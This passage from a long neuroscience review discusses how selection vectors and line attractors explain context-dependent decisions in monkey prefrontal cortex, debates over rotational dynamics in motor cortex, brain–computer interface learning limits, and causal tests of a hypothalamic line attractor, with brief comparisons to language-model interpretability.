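Monkey F's motion signals, like monkey A's, were evidence against early filtering, but its colour data were equivocal. The pattern for colour closely resembled the pattern for choice, as early filtering predicts, but there was also a weak signal along the colour axis in both contexts, which early filtering doesn't predict. The researchers said they could neither accept nor reject early filtering for colour in this monkey. The evidence against it therefore comes from motion in both monkeys and colour in monkey A.

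### A network trained on the same task

The same input reaches the same population in both contexts, and the axes don't change, yet the input moves the state towards a choice in only one context. To find a candidate mechanism, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network on a version of the task. Its units received noisy motion and colour signals and a signal for the context. Training adjusted the connections until a single linear readout produced +1 or −1 at the end of the trial, depending on the relevant evidence. The design didn't specify how the network should ignore the irrelevant input, and the context signal didn't change the strength of either input.

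The trained network's trajectories looked much like the monkeys'. The main difference was that its sideways displacements lasted as long as the input did, whereas in the monkeys they faded before the dots disappeared.

Researchers can inspect every connection in the network, which they cannot do in a monkey's brain. With the sensory inputs switched off, a numerical search found many fixed points, which in each context formed an approximate line attractor along the choice axis. Each line had a stable state at either end, one for each choice. The lines for the two contexts lay in different parts of state space, and only one existed at a time.

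The researchers then put the network at one of these fixed points and gave it a one-millisecond pulse of motion. The immediate displacement along the line was similar in both contexts. As the state settled back onto the line, it moved further in the direction of the push in the motion context, but slid back towards where it had started in the colour context.

### The selection vector

Close to a fixed point, a smooth curved rule of motion looks almost straight, and this makes the return to the line easy to analyse. If $x^*$ is the fixed point and $r = x - x^*$ is the state's distance from it, then

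$$\frac{dr}{dt} \approx A r, \qquad A_{jk} = \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_k}$$

Each entry of the matrix $A$ measures how much a small change in one coordinate affects the speed of another. Linearising means replacing the full rule with this matrix.

A line attractor puts two conditions on $A$. A displacement along the line, in direction $\rho$, does not change, so $A\rho = 0$. All other patterns of displacement decay. Suppose a brief pulse moves the state from the fixed point to $r = i$. The state will end up on the line at $c\rho$, and we want to find the number $c$.

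A matrix with such a direction $\rho$ also has a vector $s$ for which $s^{\mathsf T}A = 0$. It follows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}(s\cdot r) = s^{\mathsf T}A r = 0$$

so $s\cdot r$ stays the same throughout the return. It starts at $s\cdot i$ and ends at $c\,(s\cdot\rho)$. If the length of $s$ is chosen so that $s\cdot\rho = 1$, then

$$c = s\cdot i$$

This $s$ is the *selection vector*. Its dot product with an input gives the input's final effect on the position along the line. Since $s$ doesn't have to point along the line, an input's immediate effect on that position doesn't reliably predict its lasting effect.

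A case with two coordinates shows how this works. Let the first axis be the line attractor, and let a pulse of motion put the state at $i = (0,1)$ in both contexts. In the motion context, suppose that

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad s = (1,1)$$

The second coordinate decays, and as it does so it drives the first. The state follows the path $(1-e^{-t},\,e^{-t})$ and ends at (1, 0). This agrees with $s\cdot i = 1$. In the colour context, suppose that

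$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad s = (1,0)$$

Now the second coordinate decays without affecting the first. The state ends at (0, 0), where it was before the pulse, and $s\cdot i = 0$.

Immediately after the pulse, the activation is identical in the two contexts, and only the dynamics differ. A probe for motion would therefore give the same reading in both, as would a sparse autoencoder with an entry for motion, and neither would show whether the pulse will count as evidence or vanish. In the trained network, the selection vector did change with context, lining up with the relevant input and staying at right angles to the irrelevant one along the whole length of each line.

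$A$ can change between contexts, even though the network's connections stay the same, because the units are nonlinear. A unit responds strongly to a little extra input when it is in the middle of its range, but barely responds near the top or bottom. The context signal pushes units to different parts of their range, which changes how strongly each one passes on what it receives.

### Three ways to make evidence count

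A change in the selection vector is only one way for evidence to matter more in one context than in another. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, worked out the others. If $\Delta$ stands for the relevant context minus the irrelevant one and a bar for the average of the two, the difference in a pulse's final effect is

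$$\Delta(s\cdot i) = \bar{s}\cdot\Delta i_{\parallel} + \bar{s}\cdot\Delta i_{\perp} + \Delta s\cdot\bar{i}$$

One term, direct input modulation, is a change in the input along the line attractor from one context to the other. Another, indirect input modulation, is a change in the input at right angles to the line, which the dynamics then turn into a difference along it. The third, selection-vector modulation, is a change in the dynamics themselves. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it applies to every network whose line attractor points the same way in both contexts. Each solution can be plotted in a triangle according to the relative sizes of its three terms, with one pure mechanism at each corner.

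The two-coordinate example uses only selection-vector modulation. It would show direct input modulation instead if $s$ were $(1, 1)$ in both contexts and a pulse arrived as $(0, 1)$ when relevant and $(−1, 1)$ when irrelevant. The relevant pulse would end up one step along the line, and the irrelevant pulse at zero, because its initial push backwards would cancel the later push forwards.

To model indirect input modulation, we can add a third axis on which activity only decays, so that $s = (1,1,0)$. A relevant pulse arrives as (0, 1, 0) and an irrelevant one as (0, 0, 1). The two pulses are equally large, and an experimenter could easily decode the irrelevant one, but it has no effect on the choice. A strong irrelevant signal in the prefrontal cortex therefore counts against a filter that blocks the signal, but the inputs could still differ between contexts, because a filter could instead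 move the signal to a direction that doesn't affect the choice.

The mechanism a brain uses matters partly because it suggests where to look for the switch. If the dynamics change, the switch must act within the decision area, but if the inputs change, it could act in a sensory area or on the path from there to the decision area.

The mechanisms also differ in timing. With direct input modulation, a pulse's effects along the choice axis differ between the two contexts immediately. In the example, the effect goes from 0 to 1 in one context and from −1 to 0 in the other, so the gap is always 1. With either of the other mechanisms, the effect starts at 0 in both contexts, and a gap opens only as the state returns to the line.

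### Equally good rats with different solutions

To use this timing difference, Pagan and colleagues needed evidence that arrived in brief pulses at known times. They trained rats to listen to 1.3 seconds of randomly timed clicks, about 40 per second. Each click came from a left or right speaker and was either high or low in pitch. In some blocks of trials, the rat had to ignore pitch and turn towards the side with more clicks. In others, it had to ignore location and turn right if there were more high clicks than low ones, and left otherwise.

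The researchers recorded 3,495 neurons in seven rats. Five rats had electrodes in the frontal orienting fields, which may correspond to the monkey's frontal eye field, and two had them in the medial prefrontal cortex. When the researchers analysed these recordings in the same way as the monkey data, the trajectories looked very similar. Irrelevant clicks again displaced the state, and the direction of the choice axis differed between contexts by an average of only 1.6 degrees.

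But the gap between relevant and irrelevant clicks along the choice axis opened almost at once in some rats and slowly in others. In the same rat, it could open quickly for location and slowly for pitch. All the rats did the task well, so good performance doesn't determine the mechanism.

Differences like these could come from noisy estimates, especially since 2,047 of the neurons came from one rat and only 54 from another. Pagan and colleagues therefore tested a prediction about behaviour. If the gap grows slowly, it has no time to develop after a click just before the decision, so context should affect the weight of early clicks more than late ones. If the gap is immediate, context should affect both equally. The slopes of the neural and behavioural measures should therefore be negatively correlated, and across the seven rats and two kinds of evidence, the correlation was −0.73. Noise in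 the same clicks couldn't have produced this correlation, because the neural measure used clicks from the first half of the trial and the behavioural measure used clicks from the second half. This is good evidence that the differences are real, but 14 data points are too few to estimate their size precisely.

The timing test estimates the share of direct input modulation but can't separate indirect input modulation from selection-vector modulation, because the gap grows slowly with both. Separating them would require measuring the selection vector in each context, which the recordings didn't allow. Very fast recurrent dynamics could also look like a change in the input.

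### What training leaves out

Pagan and colleagues then trained 1,000 networks from different random starting points. Most ended up near the selection-vector corner of the triangle, as the 2013 network had. The researchers also worked out how to modify trained networks to build new ones anywhere in the triangle. Wherever they were in the triangle, these engineered networks did the task and produced average trajectories that looked like the recordings. Gradient training had mostly produced networks from one corner of the range of solutions compatible with the data, so if training tends to produce a mechanism, that is only weak evidence that a brain uses it.

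In *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, Zhang, Feng and Min (2025) give an especially clear case of a network that can't use selection-vector modulation at all. They restricted the recurrent connections to the form $W = m n^{\mathsf T}/N$, where $m$ and $n$ are vectors and $N$ is the number of units. Such a network can respond to its own activity only through the weighted sum $n\cdot r$, where $r$ holds the units' firing rates. With $D$ as the diagonal matrix of the units' sensitivities, the linearised rule is

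$$\tau\frac{dr}{dt} = -r + DWr + Di$$

The condition $s^{\mathsf T}(-I + DW) = 0$ then forces $s$ to be a multiple of $n$, whatever $D$ is. Context can change $D$, and therefore the effective input $Di$, but not the direction of the selection vector. These networks still learned the task, and their average trajectories still contained clear traces of the irrelevant input. To get pure selection-vector modulation, Zhang and colleagues built a network with an additional component in its connections for each of the two inputs.

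How we define a network's state can also affect which mechanism it appears to use. The original analysis of the 2013 network used each unit's total input, before the nonlinearity that turns it into a firing rate. Pagan and colleagues point out that context can't change the sensory input in those coordinates, so every solution has to look like selection-vector modulation. They used firing rates for their own 1,000 networks, so their finding that training favours selection-vector modulation isn't an artefact of using total inputs.

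The difference can be seen in a two-unit circuit, where a sensory unit excites a choice unit that holds on to whatever it receives. In one context, inhibition keeps the sensory unit below its firing threshold, so a pulse raises its total input without making it fire, and the choice unit receives nothing. If the state consists of total inputs, the pulse is (0, 1) in both contexts and the matrices are the two from the worked example, so this is selection-vector modulation. If the state consists of firing rates, the matrix is the same in both contexts but the pulse becomes (0, 0) in the context where the sensory unit is silent, so this is indirect input modulation. The circuit behaves the same way under both descriptions, so a claim about mechanism has to specify which quantities make up the state.

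### Two models that fit equally well

The 2013 comparison between monkeys and network was by eye, and the network's activity resembled the recordings only in outline. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, instead fitted dynamical models directly to the monkey recordings. Their models have the form

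$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B_m u_m(t) + B_c u_c(t)$$

where $x$ is a state with relatively few dimensions, $u_m$ and $u_c$ are motion and colour inputs, and the matrices $B_m$ and $B_c$ determine where these inputs enter. Each unit's predicted response is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $x$. The inputs themselves were estimated from the recordings, since nobody had measured them.

In one group of models, $A$ could differ between contexts while the inputs stayed fixed, as in the trained network. In another, $A$ stayed fixed while $B_m$ and $B_c$ could differ. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues tested the models by leaving out each of the 36 displays in turn and predicting the responses to it. Both groups predicted the responses about equally well, and both reproduced the trajectories that had seemed to rule out changes in the input. Models in which neither $A$ nor the inputs could change did much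 worse. The recordings therefore show that something changes with context but don't settle what it is.

Moderate changes in input were enough. For monkey A, the motion input was on average 38% weaker when it was irrelevant than when it was relevant, and the colour input was 22% weaker. The inputs also changed direction, by about 33 degrees for motion and 25 for colour. Some studies of attention have found similar reductions in strength in sensory areas, so a change in input is a realistic alternative.

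The worked example shows how such a tie can arise. The path $(1-e^{-t},\,e^{-t})$ came from a matrix in which the second coordinate drives the first. The other matrix, in which it doesn't, produces exactly the same path when given an external input of $e^{-t}$ along the first axis. Real fits are more constrained, because the same few inputs have to account for many conditions. These fits also penalised strong inputs, but the tie remained.

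Soldado-Magraner and colleagues ran the same comparison on simulated recordings from a trained network whose inputs, by design, didn't depend on context. Models with context-dependent inputs fitted this activity as well as the correct kind of model did, so a model with the wrong mechanism can still fit well. The incorrect fits showed some warning signs, such as needing very many dimensions, but neither kind of model showed such signs when fitted to the monkey data.

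Both kinds of model also suggest that a single line attractor is too simple. The best ones had 16 to 18 dimensions, and 35% to 55% of their activity patterns decayed slowly relative to the length of a trial, compared with only 20% to 22% in the trained network. In monkey A, evidence first built up along directions where activity rotated and faded fairly quickly, then moved to a more lasting direction close to the original choice axis. Monkey F showed weaker signs of these two stages, and the trained network had no equivalent, although its trajectories had looked similar to the monkeys'.

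Perturbing the neurons directly might distinguish the two mechanisms. In simulations, models with context-dependent dynamics amplified the effect of certain perturbations before it faded, whereas in models with context-dependent inputs the effect only shrank. The models differed much less in their responses to brief changes in the dots on the screen, so an experiment would probably have to alter prefrontal activity itself.

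### Suppression in a circuit of eight nodes

In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) challenge a more basic part of the 2013 account, the finding that irrelevant evidence is barely weaker than relevant evidence. They argue that the method used to find the axes was bound to produce this result. Regression finds directions that correlate with motion or colour but does not model how the variables affect one another, so a direction can correlate perfectly with motion and have no effect on the choice.

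Their alternative is to fit a small circuit to the activity of the whole population. The circuit has eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. If $x$ is the activity of these nodes and $y$ the activity of all the recorded units, then

$$y = Qx, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = -x + f(w_{\text{rec}}x + w_{\text{in}}u)$$

The columns of $Q$ give each node a direction in the large state space, and $w_{\text{rec}}$ contains the connections between nodes. The function $f$ sets negative values to zero, and $u$ is the input. The fitted model must also produce the right choices.

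Langdon and Engel first applied this to an artificial network of 50 units that had learned the colour and motion task. The small circuit explained 96% of the variance in the network's activity. In the circuit, the motion-context node inhibits the colour nodes, and the colour-context node inhibits the motion nodes. This inhibition is an old and simple idea about how the brain might do such tasks, and the two-unit circuit with the silenced sensory unit is a smaller version of it.

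They then checked the circuit against the network's real connections, which the fit hadn't used. When translated into the eight directions, the real connections correlated with the fitted ones at 0.89. The circuit also predicted that weakening the inhibition from motion context to colour would let colour influence the network's choices in the motion context. This happened when they made the corresponding change to the network's connections. The same kind of inhibition appeared in all the groups of solutions they found among 200 trained networks.

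To explain why regression had given a different result, they trained a linear decoder to read motion from the 50-unit network. Irrelevant motion was as strong as relevant motion along the decoder's axis, but much weaker along the circuit's motion axis. They then pushed the network's activity along each axis by the same amount. The push along the circuit's axis shifted the network's choices as expected, but the push along the decoder's axis did very little, which showed that the decoder had found information the network hardly used.

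When Langdon and Engel fitted their circuit to the recordings from monkeys A and F, they again found weaker signals for irrelevant motion and colour, and inhibition from context. When they set all the connections between nodes to zero, irrelevant signals were weakened less, much as in the earlier analyses. The full circuit also correctly predicted that, on trials where motion and colour pointed to different choices, irrelevant signals would be stronger when the monkey chose wrongly.

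The evidence is much stronger for the artificial network than for the monkeys. In the monkeys, the eight directions accounted for only 11% and 7% of the total variance, and nobody pushed the activity along them to see whether the choice changed. The error trials support a link with behaviour, but they can't show that the weaker signals protect the choice. The circuit also has a fixed form, so a good fit can't rule out mechanisms that the form doesn't allow. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues found that fixed inputs and moderately changing ones can both account for the same recordings.

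The suppression result also conflicts less with the selection vector than it seems to. Langdon and Engel found selection vectors in their own networks and describe them as a local, linear description of the inhibitory circuit. The selection vector can be used to calculate how far a pulse will finally move the state, and the circuit shows which connections produce that movement. The remaining disagreement is over how much irrelevant evidence reaches the parts of the prefrontal cortex that drive the choice.

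### Recordings, weights and features

Recorded activity shows that the population carries motion and colour in both contexts, that something about their processing changes with context, and that a complete early block of irrelevant motion is unlikely. With precisely timed pulses, it can also be used to estimate how much of the change is direct input modulation. But a selection vector describes how the population would respond to a push to its state, including pushes that may never have occurred during the recording. The same average trajectories can fit many selection vectors if the unmeasured inputs also differ in the right way. Recording more neurons wouldn't necessarily help. It would be more useful to measure the inputs, make simultaneous recordings that preserve trial-to-trial variation, or run experiments that push the state.

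If the weights are known, the problem mostly disappears for the network in question. A researcher can calculate $A$, $s$ and $i$ in each context, predict the effect of an input that the network has never received, and edit a connection to check. Langdon and Engel used this approach to show that one direction for motion drove the choice and another didn't. Whether one analyses total inputs or firing rates still affects what one calls the mechanism, but not what the network will do. As the engineered networks demonstrate, knowing the weights doesn't show that a brain works in the same way.

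Language-model researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists because they have the weights of the networks they study. But if they look only at activations, they can still run into the same problem as in the monkey experiment. A list of features for motion, colour, context and choice would describe much of what Mante and colleagues saw, including the presence of irrelevant motion, but researchers couldn't tell from the list whether that motion would affect the choice.

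Adding arrows between the features would help. In a linear description of one context, the arrow from motion to choice has strength $s\cdot i$, which is large in the motion context and close to zero in the colour context. Two such graphs would show that the effect changes, but not why. Attribution graphs have the same limit because their attention is frozen. The eight-node circuit does explain the change, at least in the artificial network, using labelled directions and signed connections. Unlike a list of features, it includes a rule for how the nodes act on one another over time, including the inhibition by which context silences a sensory node.

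## Motor cortex and tests of whether trajectories are real

The recordings from the colour and motion task weren't enough to determine which mechanism had produced them. In motor cortex, which helps to generate movement, critics questioned whether smooth paths through state space reflect a dynamical rule at all, since smooth signals can look lawful simply because of how researchers plot them. Neuroscientists have argued about this for more than a decade, and the most useful evidence has come from experiments in which animals try to change their own neural activity or researchers change it directly.

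### Rotations during reaching

Most theories of motor cortex assumed that its neurons represent properties of a movement, such as the velocity of the hand or the position of the target. Researchers disagreed about which properties, partly because the responses of single neurons are so hard to interpret. Many neurons fire in several bursts during one reach, and the reaches a neuron prefers during preparation have almost no relation to those it prefers during movement. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues proposed in *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012) that motor cortex is better understood as a dynamical system that generates movement, and that its neurons' apparent tuning to movement properties is incidental.

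The researchers analysed 469 single neurons from four monkeys, plus 364 single and multi-unit recordings from electrode arrays in two of them. A monkey saw a target, waited for a go cue and then reached. In some experiments, the reach followed a curved path around barriers. Each of the nine data sets had 27 to 108 kinds of reach. For each kind, they averaged each neuron's firing over trials with nearly identical movements.

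To look for rotation, they first used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in state space along which activity varies most. They kept the top six, and within them fitted the rule

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Mx, \qquad M^{\mathsf T} = -M$$

The condition on $M$ means that $x^{\mathsf T}Mx = 0$, so the state always moves at right angles to its own position vector and never gets closer to the origin or further from it. In two dimensions, the rule and its solution are

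$$M = \begin{pmatrix}0&-\omega\\ \omega&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad x(t) = r\,\big(\cos(\omega t+\varphi),\ \sin(\omega t+\varphi)\big)$$

The starting state determines the radius $r$ and phase $\varphi$, which can differ between reaches. The rotation speed $\omega$ is the same for all reaches. This method, called jPCA, finds the plane with the fastest fitted rotation.

In that plane, the state rotated in the same direction for every kind of reach, including reaches in opposite directions. The plane accounted for 28% of the variance on average, almost as much as the second and third principal components together (29%). Two or three such planes, with rotations at different speeds, accounted for 50% to 70%. The rotations lasted at most one and a half cycles. The state at the end of preparation largely predicted the path the state then took.

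Churchland and colleagues saw similar rotations in swimming leeches and in a walking monkey, where rhythmic activity is expected. A single reach isn't rhythmic, but they concluded that the brain may build it from similar rotations. They also simulated neurons tuned to velocity, or to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, matching the recordings in neuron count and noise. The simulated activity didn't rotate consistently, and neither did the monkeys' muscle activity. Yet a model with two fixed-frequency rotations, in which only amplitude and phase changed from reach to reach, could reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99.

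The muscle fit shows that rotations could drive a reach, but waves with adjustable amplitudes and phases can match many smooth curves. Comparing fast and slow reaches is more informative. If neurons represented velocity, their activity should unfold faster in a faster reach. In the two monkeys tested, the rotation was larger for fast reaches but slightly slower (8.8 radians per second versus 9.8 for slow reaches in one monkey, and 12.2 versus 13.5 in the other).

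### Circles from a firing sequence

Two neurons whose firing follows a sine and a cosine trace out a circle when plotted against each other. The state of any population also rotates if its neurons peak one after another. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*, argued that the rotations found in motor cortex only reflect this kind of sequence. They sorted the 218 neurons in one of the 2012 data sets, which covered 108 kinds of reach, by when their average response peaked. Activity passed through the neurons in roughly the same order for every reach.

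They then simulated 218 neurons unrelated to movement. Each fired in a single bump, one millisecond after the previous neuron, and the bump's height was random for each condition. At first, jPCA returned noise. When they delayed the whole sequence in half of the conditions, jPCA returned circular trajectories.

The delay mattered because of a preparatory step. By default, jPCA subtracts each neuron's average response across conditions, which removes any wave that all conditions share. Ignoring the random heights, suppose neuron $i$ responds as $g(t-\tau_i)$ in half of the conditions and $g(t-\tau_i-\Delta)$ in the rest. Subtracting the average leaves

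$$\pm\tfrac{1}{2}\big[g(t-\tau_i) - g(t-\tau_i-\Delta)\big]$$

with a plus sign in one half and a minus sign in the other. What remains is still a wave that passes through the neurons in the same order, so both groups rotate in the same direction from opposite starting points. When the simulated neurons all peaked together, the circles disappeared, with or without the delay.

Lebedev and colleagues consider the subtraction arbitrary, while Churchland and colleagues included it to exclude trivial explanations. The subtraction does make the test harder to pass. When Lebedev and colleagues shuffled the conditions separately for each real neuron, the shared firing order survived, but jPCA with its default settings no longer found rotations. A shared order alone therefore doesn't reproduce the 2012 result, although one with timing differences between reaches might. Lebedev and colleagues added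 a delay of 100 milliseconds to the shuffled data, which seems large given how carefully Churchland and colleagues had aligned their trials to the start of movement. Still, the simulation shows that rotations don't imply that the neurons drive one another. Neurons can fire in sequence because they receive the same input at different lags, or because they belong to different stages of processing.

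### Oscillations from smoothness

Maxwell Shinn's 2023 work on "phantom oscillations" identified a broader problem, which affects PCA itself. Imagine a large population in which each neuron's activity wanders at random, independently of the others. No rule connects one neuron to another, and nothing oscillates. But activity at one moment resembles activity at the next, and PCA looks for the most efficient way to describe such slow change. If the recording lasts from 0 to $T$, the state's position along the $k$th component approaches

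$$\cos\!\left(\frac{k\pi t}{T}\right), \quad \text{with variance proportional to } \frac{1}{k^2}$$

The first component explains about 61% of the variance and the second about 15%, so a plot of the two looks like a good summary of the data. The plotted curve is a parabola because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. It turns halfway through the recording, even though nothing happened at that point.

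Small differences in timing have a similar effect. If a response $g(t)$ is delayed by a small $\delta$, it becomes approximately $g(t) - \delta g'(t)$. For a single bump, $g'$ goes up and then down, so variation in timing adds a component that looks like one cycle of an oscillation. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's work, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that very different data sets can therefore have almost the same principal components.

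Phantom oscillations can be recognised because each component has its own frequency and lower frequencies explain more variance, as *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes in a study of artificial networks. A rotation requires two patterns at the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, so phantom oscillations don't fully explain the motor-cortex result. Increasing variance at lower frequencies also doesn't prove that a pattern is spurious. *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* (2026) reports that larger components also changed more slowly in all its recordings of brain activity, as its theory of network dynamics predicts.

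A plotted path needs support from evidence outside the plot. For example, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses PCA to follow transformers during training. It treats a trend in the plotted paths as meaningful only because the models' errors on unfamiliar data show the same trend.

### Better controls, and what they leave open

A good control for a population result is to compare the recordings with artificial data that share their simpler properties but are otherwise random. In 2017, Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham, who was on the 2012 team, published a general method for making such data. Their artificial populations match the real one's averages and its correlations across times, neurons and conditions, so they are as smooth as the recordings and have the same overall dimension. If the artificial data rotate as strongly as the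 recordings, the rotation is a by-product of those properties. In the motor-cortex data, a linear dynamical rule fitted the real activity better than it fitted the artificial activity.

That answers the objection that smoothness alone creates the rotations. The dispute about firing order is harder to settle with recordings. In 2016, Jonathan Michaels and colleagues simulated tuned neurons that fired in a consistent sequence. The simulated population activity also rotated, but they concluded from shuffled data that a dynamical system explained the real recordings better. Lebedev and colleagues object that some of this shuffling may have prevented jPCA from detecting rotations that were still there.

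If the dynamics are real, a model of them should also be useful on data it hasn't seen. *Single-trial dynamics of motor cortex and their applications to brain-machine interfaces* reports that models fitted on different days had similar dynamics, and that using these dynamics helped to estimate the population state from noisy single trials. The fitted dynamics included a lot of exponential decay, so they weren't purely rotational. *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements in people with ALS* found similar rotational structure in two people with paralysis who controlled a cursor with their finger movements, so the structure is unlikely to be a coincidence peculiar to a few trained monkeys.

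None of this shows that motor cortex generates the rotations itself. Churchland and colleagues had said that the circuit might include the spinal cord and structures beneath the cortex. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, monkeys corrected their posture after a machine pushed their arm, and rotations appeared in both motor cortex and somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body. Activity in artificial networks that controlled a model arm also rotated, even without recurrent connections, because the feedback from the arm rotated. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, a follow-up that Lebedev co-wrote, argues that rotations and waves of activity are usually the same phenomenon. That could well be true, but calling the pattern a wave doesn't explain what produces it.

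### Learning within the usual subspace

A *brain–computer interface* allows a more direct test. Electrodes record neurons in motor cortex, and a program called the decoder turns their activity into cursor movements. As *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties of the cortical neural circuits for voluntary motor control in non-human primates* explains, the recorded neurons are the decoder's only input, and the experimenter decides exactly how they move the cursor. This removes the usual uncertainty about which neurons cause a movement, and it lets the experimenter change the decoder to see whether the animal can adapt.

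Patrick Sadtler and colleagues did this with two monkeys in 2014. The researchers recorded about 90 units and found that most of the shared variation in their activity lay in a subspace of about ten dimensions. The monkeys first moved a cursor to targets with an intuitive decoder, and then the researchers switched to one of two kinds of altered decoder.

Suppose, for example, that a population has three neurons and the first two always fire at the same rate, so every natural state has the form $(p, p, q)$. At first, $p$ moves the cursor sideways and $q$ moves it up and down. If the experimenter swaps these roles, the monkey can still reach every target with patterns it already produces. But the experimenter can instead make sideways movement depend on the difference between the first two neurons' rates. That difference is zero in every natural state, so the monkey has to make the two neurons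 fire at different rates.

Within a single day's session, the monkeys usually made good progress with decoders that only required them to use the existing subspace in a new way, but they learned much less when the decoder required activity outside it. This difference would be hard to explain if the ten dimensions were just a convenient summary of the recordings. It suggests that the correlations reflect limits on what the circuit can do quickly.

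Emily Oby and colleagues reported in 2019 that monkeys could overcome these limits, learning the harder kind of decoder over several days of gradual training as new patterns of activity appeared. Fast learning inside the subspace could also involve changes in wiring. In the simulations of *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, changes to recurrent connections reproduced the monkeys' difference in learning between the two kinds of decoder, while the network's activity mostly stayed in its original subspace. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, a 2026 simulation study, also found larger errors when a changed decoder required activity outside the subspace, with recurrent connections fixed at the moment of the change.

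Activity is also constrained within the subspace. The cursor moves in only two dimensions, so activity in eight of the ten dimensions doesn't affect it and could in principle vary freely. Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018) found in *Constraints on neural redundancy* that activity in these eight dimensions depended on activity in the two that moved the cursor, closely enough for the researchers to predict its distribution.

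### Asking monkeys to run activity backwards

Sadtler and colleagues tested which states the population could reach, but not whether it had to visit them in a particular order, which is the central claim about dynamics. A swinging pendulum, for example, goes round a loop in only one direction when its position is plotted against its velocity. To go the other way, its position would have to decrease while its velocity was positive, which is impossible. If a law $dx/dt = F(x)$ produces a path, running it backwards requires $-F(x)$ at every point. If the path only reflects a series of commands that the animal can rearrange, running it backwards should be much easier.

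Oby and colleagues tested this in three monkeys in an experiment published in 2025. They again recorded about 90 units and reduced the activity to ten dimensions. The monkeys moved a cursor back and forth between two targets, A and B. With the usual decoder, the routes from A to B and from B to A looked much alike on the screen. But the researchers found another two-dimensional view of the same ten dimensions in which the two routes followed clearly different curves.

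They then connected the cursor to this second view, so the monkeys could see the curves. The monkeys were free to straighten them, but the two routes stayed distinct. In the most demanding test, the researchers required the monkeys to start at the far end of a natural route and follow it in reverse. The monkeys couldn't do it, even though they lost their reward when they failed, and their neural activity stayed close to its normal course.

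The result is strong evidence that the time course reflects a constraint and isn't an artefact of PCA. Longer training might have helped the animals succeed, as it did with the outside-subspace decoders. The constraint could also lie in the areas that send input to motor cortex. Neither possibility would make the trajectory an artefact.

A list of features would omit this constraint, because the forward and reversed paths consist of the same states, with the same features at the same strengths.

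### Pushing a line attractor in the hypothalamus

With a brain–computer interface, the animal has to change its own neural activity. Experimenters can also change that activity directly, which is needed for the reasons given in the previous section's discussion of selection vectors. The clearest example so far comes from the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain that controls drives such as hunger and aggression.

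*An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (Nair, Karigo et al., 2023) fitted a dynamical model to the activity of hypothalamic neurons in male mice during fights. Most patterns of activity in the model faded quickly, but one had a time constant of more than 50 seconds. Activity moved along this slow direction as the encounters escalated, so the direction might represent how aggressive the mouse is. But activity along it might also change slowly because the input does, since the smell of a rival lingers.

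Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) distinguished between these explanations in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. They found the same dynamics in mice whose heads were held still while they watched other mice fight. This let them image the neurons under a microscope, identify those that contributed to the slow direction, and activate chosen cells with focused light.

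In a true line attractor, a push along the line should fade slowly, and a push away from it should disappear almost at once. With a time constant of 50 seconds, a push along the line still has $e^{-0.4}$, or about 67%, of its effect after 20 seconds, so a second push adds to what is left of the first. Vinograd and colleagues found that repeated pulses to neurons that contributed to the line added up and moved the state along it, while activity pushed off the line quickly returned. External input was the same throughout, so a slow input can't explain the difference.

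They also stimulated single cells and measured which others responded. By this measure, neurons that contributed to the attractor were selectively connected, and the connections were stronger in mice whose attractors were more stable. This links the path in state space to the circuit that may produce it. The mice's heads were held still, so they couldn't attack anything, which makes the experiment better evidence for the dynamics than for their effect on behaviour.

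A companion study of female mice during mating, *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, used a less precise perturbation in freely moving animals. Briefly inhibiting the network moved its activity off the line, and the activity then returned to the nearest fixed point. The researchers did this at several positions along the line; if the system had a single resting state, activity would have returned to the same place every time. A model fitted without data from the inhibition and the 20 seconds after it also predicted the path back.

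The direction of the push is essential in such experiments. *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations*, which tested for a line attractor in the habenula, an area involved in reward, notes that a random push in a large state space will be nearly at right angles to the selection vector. For 100 neurons, the typical overlap between a random direction and a fixed one is about $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. Recovery from a random push is therefore consistent with both a line attractor and a network that stores nothing. To show that the line stores a quantity, an experimenter has to push activity along it and see the change last.

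### Ten dimensions or thousands

The ten-dimensional subspace in the brain–computer interface experiments seems to conflict with results from visual cortex. In 2019, Carsen Stringer and colleagues showed mice 2,800 natural images while recording about 10,000 neurons. The $n$th principal component of the responses had variance roughly proportional to $1/n$, for as many components as they could measure. If 1,000 components follow that pattern exactly, the first ten account for only 39% of the variance, and reaching 80% takes more than 200.

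Separating intrinsic from embedding dimension resolves much of the conflict. In his essay *Dimensionality* (2026), Matthew Perich gives the example of grid cells, neurons in rats that track the animal's location, for which three different numbers are all correct. A recording may include more than 100 of these cells, but their activity fits mostly into six flat dimensions, the embedding dimension. Within those six, the activity lies on a doughnut-shaped surface where two coordinates specify a position, so the intrinsic dimension is two. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool warn in *The geometry of cognition* (2026) that methods for finding such curved shapes can distort them, so the results need checking.

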